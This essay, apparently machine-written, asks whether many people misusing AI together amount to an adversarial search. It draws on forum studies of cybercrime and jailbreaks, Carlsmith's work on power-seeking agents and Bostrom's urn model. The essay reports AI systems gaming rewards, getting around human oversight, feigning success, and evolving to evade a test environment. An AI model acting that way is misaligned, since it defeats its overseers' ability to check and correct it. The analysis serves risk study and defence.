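# Whether mass human misuse of widely available AI acts as an adversarial optimizer

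## The recoverability argument and the adversary it leaves out

Widely available AI models are models that almost anyone can use, through a public service or by downloading them. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them to defraud, harass, break into computers or plan violence. The term *misuser* covers anyone who deliberately uses a model to do harm or break the law. The total danger from misusers depends on more than their number. If a million people misuse the same model in different ways, the results could resemble unrelated accidents, which banks, police forces, hospitals and software companies clear up as they do other trouble. The attempts could also amount to a single search for gaps in a society's defences, with people repeating whichever attempts succeed. The damage on the first day could be the same in both cases, but they would differ once defenders had repaired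 what they could see.

A million misusers is a modest assumption. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to figures OpenAI gave at a briefing on 2 December 2026, reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A million would be about one in every 1,200 of those weekly users, though this is a calculation, not a measured rate. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta claims more than a billion for its assistant, with the warning that monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run privately, add users whom no company counts, although these models trail the strongest commercial ones.

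The number of people who use AI overstates how much they use it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the tools accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. We can use user figures to estimate roughly how many people could try something harmful, but not whether their attempts build on one another.

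### Recoverable harm and breadth

A harm is recoverable if society can later repair the damage and regain its long-term prospects. By this standard, a murder is recoverable even though the victim's death is permanent, and so is a war that kills millions if the survivors can rebuild. Researchers call irrecoverable harm existential. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) defines existential risks as those that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She writes that writers usually separate these from "social" risks, such as disinformation, discrimination and malicious use, by how widely the harm reaches and whether it is limited and recoverable.

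Breadth-driven harm comes from many people in many places using a model, rather than from any one system's exceptional ability. An example is ten thousand people each running a modest fraud with a chatbot. Harm from a single system that gets past every security team on earth would not be breadth-driven.

The recoverability argument connects the two ideas. Authors mostly rely on it in passing, so the premises below are a reconstruction:

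1. Breadth-driven harms arrive as many separate events, none of which is irrecoverable by itself.
2. People notice harms of each kind, contain them, and correct whatever let them happen, so a failure becomes less likely to recur once someone has seen it.
3. The harms could become irrecoverable only by defeating that response: by escaping notice, by outrunning containment, or by undoing the corrections.
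4. *No adversary selects the failures.* Nothing searches through the possible harms for those that would defeat the response.
5. Failures that nobody selects will seldom be of the kind that defeats it.

These premises imply that breadth-driven harms will very probably stay recoverable. Premise 4 is the one that mass misuse puts in doubt, and premise 5 supports the conclusion only if premise 4 holds.

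Premise 2 has a fair amount of historical support. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices to which automated high-frequency trading may have contributed. Regulators then introduced new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to policy, recommending resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. The example also hints at a weakness in the argument, because a trader who wanted to crash the market would start by studying the thresholds at which circuit breakers trip, which a malfunctioning trading program would not do.

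The history is mixed, though. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and emissions are still a problem today. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses this record to argue that recognising a problem is different from solving it. The argument could also fail at premise 3, as well as at premise 4. Kasirzadeh criticises premise 3 by arguing that small disruptions can accumulate, without any adversary, until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse.

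### The reactor and the agent

Carlsmith's report, written at the funder Open Philanthropy, also makes an argument close to the recoverability argument. The report is about AI systems that seek power in ways their developers did not intend. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He explains his focus on power-seeking by comparing these systems with technology that merely breaks.

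A nuclear meltdown can do enormous damage, and the contamination is hard to contain and clean up, but it is not trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. A misaligned agent, meaning an AI system pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, would try to do both, perhaps with more intelligence than the people working to contain it. Carlsmith argues that systems that do not seek power may still cause a great deal of harm, but the power they already have limits that harm, and they will not fight to keep their power when people move to stop them. He therefore sees much less reason to expect that people would let such a problem grow into an existential one before they spotted it and put it right.

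He draws this line within *unintended* AI behaviour, and misuse is hard to place on either side of it. A chatbot that drafts fraudulent letters is as passive as the reactor. It does what its user wants and doesn't resist when the provider closes the account. But the user may resist, by opening another account, moving to another model or changing the letter. So somebody is trying, but that alone does not make premise 4 false. A burglar who runs from the police is their adversary, but it would be odd to say he is searching for the weak points of civilisation. Premise 4 fails if the separate efforts of many misusers together select for the worst failures, or if one misuser can search for those failures alone.

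Carlsmith says in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses resemble his misaligned agents more closely than reactors do, because they are optimised for self-replication, but that they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Bacteria become resistant to a drug because some variants survive it and multiply, without any bacterium working out how the drug functions. A population can therefore work against a repair even if none of its members plans to, and this possibility makes a crowd of misusers hard to classify.

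### Why a chosen failure is worse than a random one

A combination lock with three wheels of 100 positions each has a million possible settings. Suppose the lock has a flaw that makes each wheel give very slightly when it reaches its correct position. Ordinary use would hardly ever expose this. The owner dials the right code, and children who spin the wheels idly open the lock about once in a million spins. After ten years, the lock's record would look close to perfect.

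A burglar is opening a combination lock with three wheels of 100 positions each, and the wheels have enough slack that he can feel when one is right. He turns the first wheel until it gives, leaves it there, and moves to the second, so he tries at most 300 positions. Without the slack, he would face a million possible settings. In general, for a lock with *n* wheels of *k* positions, someone guessing at random faces *k*ⁿ settings, while someone who can tell when a single wheel is right faces at most *n* × *k*. The burglar's method is an adaptive search, meaning that it uses the results of earlier tries. It works better than random guessing because he gets a signal of partial success and keeps what he has gained.

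The lock's good record was accurate, but it only covered wear and tear. Unlike wear and tear, the burglar also chooses when the lock fails. He will pick a night when the house is empty, and he can go on to every other door with the same model. If the manufacturer tightens the wheels, he will look at the hinges.

If a million strangers each try one random setting on the lock, the chance that at least one of them opens it is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. So a large enough crowd does find rare failures by luck. The stranger who opens the lock takes what is behind the door, but the next one still starts from nothing. If the strangers instead tell one another where a wheel gave, and each continues from there, 300 of them are enough. Sharing what they learn turns their separate attempts into a search, even if the crowd is no larger. The 63% also shows how much the recoverability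 argument depends on premise 1, because if opening the door even once did irrecoverable harm, luck alone would probably be enough to cause it.

Most engineering fields developed by dealing with random failures. Aircraft and bridges became safe partly because engineers could learn from crashes and collapses that did limited damage. Carlsmith suggests that computer security may be the closest existing analogue to the problem of misaligned agents, because its practitioners must anticipate an opponent's strategies. He also argues that a facility storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, though a bridge need not, because given those stakes such an attack is not unlikely enough to ignore. When a single failure could be unrecoverable, a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of safety, and it is weaker still if someone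 may be choosing the conditions.

### A test for an adversarial optimizer

An adversarial optimizer is a process that tries many options, keeps those that best defeat a defence, and adjusts when the defence changes. To decide whether mass misuse fits that description, it helps to split the definition into parts. The test below is this reference's own and should not be attributed to Carlsmith or to anyone else. An adversarial optimizer needs:

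1. *variation*: people or programs try many different things;
2. *selection*: a goal separates the tries that worked from the rest;
3. *retention*: successful tries persist, and later ones start from them;
4. *adjustment*: when the defence changes, the tries change in response.

To threaten recoverability, it also needs:

5. *a goal that irrecoverable harm would serve*.

The million forgetful strangers have variation and crude selection but no retention. The burglar meets the first four conditions but not the fifth. Each condition can be met to a degree, so a crowd that retains its discoveries slowly and patchily would still optimize, but slowly and unevenly.

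Machine learning supplies clear examples of the first four, because engineers build the loop on purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts, representing the work of more than 100 researchers, of AI systems that reached unexpected results. In one, David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, describes training by self-play as a process that constantly tries new strategies, adopts one when it works, and builds on such small discoveries millions of times. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. Self-play also builds in adjustment, because the program faces a better opponent after every improvement.

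The same pressure leads systems to options that their designers never meant to leave open. Dharna and colleagues report systems that got around human oversight in physical manipulation tasks, and one that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. In a simpler case from Carlsmith, engineers rewarded a program in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

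The best illustration of the fourth condition is older, and Carlsmith takes it from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated in a simulation of evolution. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and resume outside it. Ofria then randomised the test environment's inputs to make it harder to detect. The organisms evolved to perform certain tasks only some of the time, so some of the fast replicators still passed the test. Evolution got past both defences without any understanding of its opponent.

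It is uncertain how far this carries over to people. In a simulation, each try takes almost no time or money, and the computer scores it at once. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero, a successor to the Go programs, needed only hours of self-play, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades to go through a similar process, because safety considerations limited how far developers could scale up each iteration. Misusers do not share the developers' scruples about harm to others, but their attempts still take time and money and may get them arrested, and news of what worked can arrive late or not at all. The simulated cases make it plausible that a crowd could optimise without a leader or a plan, but they are not evidence that any actual crowd of misusers retains what works and adjusts well enough to do so.

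The fifth condition is separate because a very good optimizer can still be harmless to civilisation. A fraudster gains nothing from the collapse of the banking system he steals through, however well he learns to get past its checks. The condition covers people who would cause irrecoverable harm as a means to something else, as well as those who want the harm itself. Carlsmith stresses that his misaligned agent need not hate anyone, since widespread destruction might be useful to it if humans stood in its way.

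The test also doesn't require the same people to meet all five conditions. Thieves could try different methods, sort out which ones work and remember them for their own purposes, and someone with a much worse aim could then use one of those methods.

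## The view that misuse is scattered and society can absorb it

There are two ways to argue that a crowd of misusers poses no special danger. The first is that people do search for weaknesses in society's defences, as they always have, but defenders close the gaps quickly enough for the damage to stay recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue along these lines. Their argument does not depend on premise 4 of the recoverability argument, because they allow for an adversary and expect defenders to cope with it. The second is that most misusers hardly search, and repeat whatever already works until it stops working. That would support premise 4 directly, and the best evidence for it comes from a study of online crime forums.

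### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much effect. They don't rely on this delay to limit misuse. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change. They argue that the danger from misuse depends instead on the balance between offence and defence, that is, on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and how well society has prepared. On this view, a model could spread everywhere in a week and still leave people safer if it helped those who fix software more than those who break into it.

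Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restricting models is a poor way to shift the balance. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and even that took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. AI, they say, has no such physical bottleneck. The techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities from misusers would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable commercial models, and then whatever came next. Its protection would still depend entirely on restricting access, and a single discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat the restrictions. The damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences in the meantime.

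The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to agree about the chokepoint. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes their joint warning of June 2026 to mean that nobody can now reserve AI's offensive cyber capabilities for well-meaning users. But the agencies are more pessimistic about what follows, warning that AI is making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated.

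Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use phishing to explain why they would not put the main defence inside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing, because that depends on what the user does with it. Mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites and trained staff act later, when the email's purpose is easier to see. These defences work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email, and different people run them. The essays extend the point to biological weapons. A model may supply information, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skill that is hard to write down. Governments can intervene at each of these stages,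 for example by screening synthetic biology orders.

Defences spread out like this work very well against scattered attempts. If a fraud has to pass four of them, and each independently stops nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 gets through. A fraudster who could search adaptively, like the burglar at the combination lock, would need only about 40 tries, ten for each defence. These figures are invented, and the comparison, which is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, leaves out that real defenders might change their defences during those 40 tries. But it shows that the protection resilience gives depends partly on whether misusers can learn from their failures.

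### Worms, teenagers and bug-finding tools

The historical argument for resilience is that it has already worked against people trying to do damage. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in losses. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at distributing fixes. The remedy did not involve restricting access to computers or the internet. These measures helped against worms from any source.

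Their other main example is closer to AI. Fuzzers are programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would trigger errors. For years both have found flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone can download them free. Attackers could use them as easily as defenders, but they became mainly defensive tools because organisations that defend software paid for much of their development and could run them with deeper access to their own systems than an outsider has. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why the further improvement from language models should require extraordinary government measures when society absorbed the earlier tools without them.

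These cases support the recoverability argument better than the Flash Crash does, because people wrote the worms. The attackers also chose sensible targets. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a great many machines shared the same flaws, to warn against letting the world depend on a handful of AI models.

They write that for a brief period the balance between attackers and defenders was "completely upset", and 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites and search engines. They think government action on cybersecurity would plausibly have reduced the harm. They also think AI may upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, and they accept that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Resilience needs money and coordination from many public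 bodies, and they call the American government's record on it underwhelming. They claim only that society can absorb misuse if it invests in doing so, and by their own account it has not invested enough.

The record also comes from a field where almost all damage can be repaired. A web shop that a teenager knocks offline can reopen the next day, and a company can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup. Defenders in these cases had time to learn from successful attacks. This history is good evidence that people can recover from a determined attacker in such a field, but weaker evidence about fields where more of the damage is permanent.

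### A hundred million forum posts

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a "striking dearth" of knowledge about how threat actors actually use AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for evidence on forums used by low-level cybercriminals. They searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark-web forums, covering more than 15 years. They kept every thread in which a post matched a term such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "model", which gave them 808,526 threads. After they removed those that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, 97,895 remained, running up to 10 December 2025.

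A program then sorted these threads by similarity into 122 topics, 11 of which the researchers identified as about AI. Those topics never had more than 100 threads a month. The count is probably too low, because when the researchers checked the program against six forum boards that were openly about AI, it had failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

The main findings come from reading forum threads. Two researchers read 3,203 threads: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the language model's picks, though roughly 80% relevant, were mostly long threads about coding and on their own would have given a badly misleading idea of what forum users did with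 AI.

Hughes and colleagues interpret all this by treating cybercrime as an ecosystem of small technology start-ups. The early hackers of the 1980s built their own tools. Since the 2000s, specialists have sold access to tools, infected machines and support as services, so customers need little technical skill. A criminal start-up has to find a way in, get past barriers such as missing skills or resources, and work out how to grow. It may then meet bottlenecks and defenders, and finally saturation, when too many competitors are after the same victims. It also faces more obstacles than a lawful start-up, because it has no outside investors, poor access to information, predatory competitors and the police to deal with. Most experiments therefore fail before they reach any scale. New technical ideas tend to come from universities, security companies and governments rather than from criminals,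 who adapt them afterwards.

A free coding assistant would solve a problem that few cybercriminals have if most of them already buy or copy ready-made scripts and their main difficulties are administration, customers and getting the money out. It would lead to many more cybercriminals if a lack of coding skill held most would-be offenders back.

### Who benefited

The forum threads mostly fit this expectation. Novices got little from coding assistants and did better with ready-made scripts. People who could already program saved some time, mainly on generic tasks they would otherwise have searched the web for, but lost part of it checking the results. Several users explained that without some knowledge of code, you can't tell which part has broken or even ask the model the right question. Many of the positive accounts were about day jobs and hobbies. Hughes and colleagues found no credible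 account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

Chatbots built for criminals did worse than their press coverage suggested. Up to late 2024, developers advertised these "Dark AI" products, such as the well-known WormGPT, on most major forums. Many people asked for free access and speculated about how the products might affect hacking, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that novices managed to learn from them or build working tools with them. Users who claimed to have developed one such product said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and complained that the media had exaggerated it.

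Interest then moved to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards. Some early ones worked, but after late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only a week or a few days. Open-weight models don't change once downloaded, so a jailbreak for one keeps working, but forum users found these models slower, more demanding of hardware and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude, with some surprise, that safeguards do real good even when people can get around them, because the extra cost and trouble discourage misuse on a large scale.

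Narayanan and Kapoor are less hopeful about safeguards inside models. They call a model's training to refuse harmful requests brittle, and grant only that it creates friction for casual misusers. The two accounts are compatible, since many of the misusers on open forums are casual. But if safeguards on commercial models explain part of the quiet on the forums, then society has avoided some misuse of capable models rather than absorbing it. And if open-weight models are only months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, the protection from those safeguards will not last long for any given level of capability.

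Newcomers to hacking also come to the forums for company, recognition and a place in a community, which a chatbot doesn't provide. They want these at least as much as instruction, and members resented machine-written replies because they came to talk to people. Hughes and colleagues therefore think commentators have overrated jailbroken models as hacking teachers. Some existing members also worried that relying on AI would erode the skills that earn respect on the forums.

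AI did catch on in businesses that already depended on automation and earned very little per victim or per click. Forum users used it to fill spam websites with text for advertising money, run social media bots, and produce messages and images for romance scams. Some sold sexualised images of real women. They also used models to disguise the patterns that platforms use to detect automated accounts. Even these markets became saturated. Website spammers complained that people were asking chatbots instead of visiting search results, and romance scammers that they were losing victims to AI companions.

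Two smaller studies point the same way. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, who examined about 160 forum threads and also found very little successful use of custom criminal models. It appears to be the study described in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which covered 163 threads by 1,661 contributors between January and July 2025, although that headline suggests that criminals' use of AI is becoming routine. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, divides the activity into six stages. The late stages, Execution and Extraction, contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. Discussion of AI was concentrated in the earlier Capability stage, where members treated it as routine. The study only partly supports the common claim that generative AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

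### Copying in place of searching

The forum study bears directly on whether a crowd searches. Drawing on research into how innovations spread, Hughes and colleagues argue that people who take up a new technology seldom explore everything it could do. Somebody finds a use that works, others copy it into neighbouring fields, and later choices build on that early success. This pattern, known as path dependence, leaves large parts of the space of options unexplored. In the lock example, the crowd would be like burglars who hear that one make of padlock opens easily and go round every garden shed that has it, without ever trying the bank.

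Hughes and colleagues expected this on theoretical grounds and did not measure how much of the space anyone had covered, but their data fit it fairly well. A common scheme on the forums was to have a chatbot write eBooks and sell them, and such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. One member posted step-by-step instructions for others. The researchers looked for groups refining each other's malware prompts, as AI image enthusiasts do with image prompts, and found none.

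But copying also preserves and spreads successful methods that would otherwise be forgotten when their inventors lost interest. So the copying that Hughes and colleagues describe narrows the search without stopping it. It suggests a population that gets stuck on methods that make easy money, and how reassuring that is depends on whether anyone outside the population keeps exploring.

### Who is missing from the forums

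The study excludes the groups most likely to explore ways of misusing AI. Hughes and colleagues set aside states and serious organised crime from the start, and open forums reveal little about invitation-only groups. State hackers show signs of a different pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* cites a Bloomberg report of 24 August 2026 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers said that these groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheap to run and refuses fewer harmful requests. Forum users had also noticed DeepSeek's lighter safeguards, but unlike state hackers, they had no institution to help them use this advantage to launch more attacks.

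Researchers who read forums also see only what members choose to post, whereas AI companies can observe use that nobody posts about, as Anthropic did in its study of banned accounts. Hoheisel, Meurs and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, note that earlier work had established little about how forum users disclose their crimes. Hughes and colleagues concede that the most effective users may have reason to keep quiet. But they argue that real gains would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier innovations did, and that someone with a repeatable method would have won status by showing it.

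This is a reasonable argument, but one of Hughes and colleagues' own results complicates it. Threads about automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, and they suggest this may be because people had worked out how to do it and had less to discuss. A lack of discussion about other misuses could also reflect success. But article writing began with a burst of open sharing, and they saw no such burst for malware or for the automated running of criminal businesses. Its absence makes hidden success less likely among people who use open forums, but is weak evidence about people who never used them.

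Counts of forum posts don't settle the matter either, because a large number of posts can contain AI keywords even if crime has changed very little. Group-IB, a company that sells security services, announced a "fifth wave" of cybercrime, citing a 371% rise since 2019 in dark-web forum posts with AI keywords. It counted 23,621 first posts about AI abuse in 2025. The keyword search by Hughes and colleagues found a similar volume, about 31,000 threads a year on average, but their language model put 97.3% of those threads outside every category to do with AI-assisted coding or hacking. That 97.3% included threads about other uses of AI.

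The most serious limitation is that the sample ends in December 2025, before the most capable models of 2026 came out. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could break through in 2026. They add that layoffs in the software industry might push skilled developers into crime, which would change the population they studied as well as its tools. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, their advice to industry is "don't panic yet". They also warn there of an immediate danger from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which could open the way to catastrophic attacks that need little effort or skill. Such attacks would be well suited to people who copy ready-made methods.

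### The five conditions

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Hughes and colleagues ask whether misusers amount to an adversarial optimizer, but their view roughly implies an answer for each condition of the test. It implies that there is *variation*, though much less than the number of misusers would suggest, because so many of them run the same scripts and schemes. It also implies that there is *selection*, but for profit, which on the forums favours methods that are cheap, dull and repeatable over ones that do enormous damage and attract the police.

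*Retention* is harder to dismiss. Jailbreaks for commercial models stop working within days, and few people build on one another's technical work, so discoveries that depend on a company's model seldom accumulate. Ready-made scripts, however, have been accumulating for decades. Proponents of the view can reply that what survives is mostly old and well known to defenders, which is true of the material that Hughes and colleagues describe.

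*Adjustment* clearly happens. Spammers changed their methods after Google changed its rankings, and some romance scammers moved to fewer, more personal conversations as victims grew suspicious of automated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this and answer that defenders adjust too, and have more money and better access to the systems under attack. On their account, the first four conditions could all hold and society could still recover from the harm.

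That leaves *a goal that irrecoverable harm would serve*, and here the view is strongest for the people who have been studied. Spammers need search engines and romance scammers need victims with bank accounts, so neither would gain from irrecoverable harm. Someone who wanted mass death would be unlikely to show up in studies of passive-income forums, because they would have no reason to advertise there. Against such a person, the view relies on the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as controls on materials and equipment, and these would have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

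## The view that many misusers together carry out an adversarial search

A defence that stops almost every attempt can still fail if people make enough attempts. Misusers can defeat it this way without a leader, a plan or any knowledge of one another. But they are only making independent guesses until they build on one another's partial successes.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, 100,000 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, a million give 63%, as with the combination lock, and ten million give 99.995%. When p is this small, the result depends almost entirely on N × p, so a safeguard that halves p leaves the overall chance of success almost unchanged if the number of attempts doubles.

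The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this kind of arithmetic to civilisation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The world could in principle rebuild after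 that, so his threshold is lower than irrecoverable harm. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The danger in the bomb example comes from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, and about 1,200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users if those users resemble everyone else. Both figures are calculated from his guess, and it would take evidence to establish whether so many people have such motives.

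The number of misusers needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage each could do. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

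He also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would need one such person or thousands to cause a catastrophe. Halving the group helps only if the number needed lies between half its present size and its full size. That range spans about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the range is 5% to 10% of it, which matches his estimate.

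### Well-meaning people who misjudge

A person can cause the damage without wanting to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of N people who all want what is best for everyone, where any member can take some action without the others' agreement. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, and p is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make it look good, then the chance that somebody acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

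In the paper's main example, the harm is as large as the typical error, so each person has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. With 20 it is about 97%, although most of them still judge correctly, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic member. One historical case is that of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859, believing a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

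This model fits the people who supply misusers, but not the misusers themselves, who mean to do harm. A researcher who publishes a dangerous technique as a warning, or a developer who releases a powerful open-weight model, may sincerely expect the benefits to outweigh the harm, and a single release can reach every misuser at once. Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should be slower to act alone, for example by imagining how everyone able to take the action would vote on it. The proposal could restrain the researcher but not a misuser, because it relies on concern for the common good. Bostrom and his co-authors also concede that unilateral acts may have done more good than harm in the past.

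A forum post, *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, applies the same reasoning to AI. Its author argues that when one person's mistake is enough for a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone able to make it, not just to people on average. The post also gives two conditions under which misuse of a model's scientific knowledge could be existential. Spreading that knowledge would have to help attackers more than defenders, and a level of understanding that people could actually reach would have to be enough to cause the catastrophe. The author suspects that both are true but withholds the reasons, on the grounds that discussing them would do harm. This may be the responsible choice, but it means others can't check the argument.

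### Why this is still a lottery

In all of these arguments, the millionth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, because the crowd doesn't retain what works and adjust its next attempts, as an adversarial optimizer must. Luck is still enough to cause irrecoverable harm if premise 1 of the recoverability argument fails, as it would with Bostrom's pathogen.

If society can survive each successful attempt at misuse, it can also repair what went wrong, so random attempts succeed less often over time. Suppose a defence has ten flaws, and a random attempt has one chance in ten million of hitting any given flaw. The total chance per attempt is one in a million. If defenders never repair anything, 29 million attempts will succeed about 29 times. If they close each flaw after its first use, the attempts will succeed at most ten times, however many more people try. The recoverability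 argument depends on repairs working this way, which they do against blind misusers but wouldn't against people who respond to each repair by looking for a new flaw nearby.

### What turns the lottery into a search

A harmful task with ten steps and ten options at each step, only one of which is right, has ten billion possible combinations. If a million people each try one at random, the chance that anybody gets it right is about one in 10,000. But if people can tell when a single step is right, they can keep it and move on to the next, so they need at most ten tries per step, or 100 in all.

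Sharing progress matters because most people give up early. Suppose each misuser can recognise a correct step but gives up after ten tries. To finish alone, a person would have to guess every step correctly on the first try, and the chance that any of a million people would do this is again about one in 10,000. If each person shares the steps solved so far, ten people are enough.

The saving depends on how often people learn whether they are on the right track:

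| When people find out whether they are right | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| After every step | 100 |
| After every two steps | 500 |
| After every five steps | 200,000 |
| Only at the end | 10,000,000,000 |

The task is the same in each row, so a defender who cannot make any step harder can still gain a great deal by hiding whether a step worked. A bank that immediately rejects a fraudulent payment and gives the reason helps the fraudster much more than one that stops the payment a day later without explanation.

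Both this example and the combination lock resemble a safe that the economist Herbert Simon used in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain how complicated things can arise. Each dial on the safe clicks at the correct setting. Simon argued that selective search always depends on feedback of this kind, either during the search or from earlier experience of a similar problem. He thought this applied both to mathematicians looking for a proof and to evolution, which has no purpose. He warned that the safe may exaggerate how much feedback shortens a search, because in that example every arrangement is equally likely.

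His other well-known example concerns two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When the first watchmaker puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. The second builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption while adding a part is one in a hundred, the first would take about 4,000 times as long per watch.

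Banning a misuser's account sets them back a long way if they have to start again, but very little if they have kept finished pieces of the work elsewhere. These pieces include the ready-made scripts that circulate on crime forums. They also include open-weight models whose safeguards someone has already removed, since the next user can start from the altered copy.

### Adaptation without a planner

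Drug-resistant bacteria show how far such a search can go without anyone conducting it. In an experiment reported in *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* (2024), researchers put *E. coli* on a large plate containing five rising concentrations of the antibiotic ampicillin. The lowest was twice the concentration needed to stop the original strain from growing. The bacteria spread to the highest concentration within nine days, and samples from the plate could withstand more than 400 times as much ampicillin as the original strain could.

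The mutations were random, but a bacterium that happened to tolerate slightly more of the drug could grow where its neighbours could not, and its descendants started from there. Like Simon's clicks, the rising concentrations made partial progress useful. If the plate had gone straight from no drug to the highest dose, slightly better tolerance would not have helped at the boundary. For the same reason, a series of slightly stricter safeguards may be easier to get past than one large increase in strictness.

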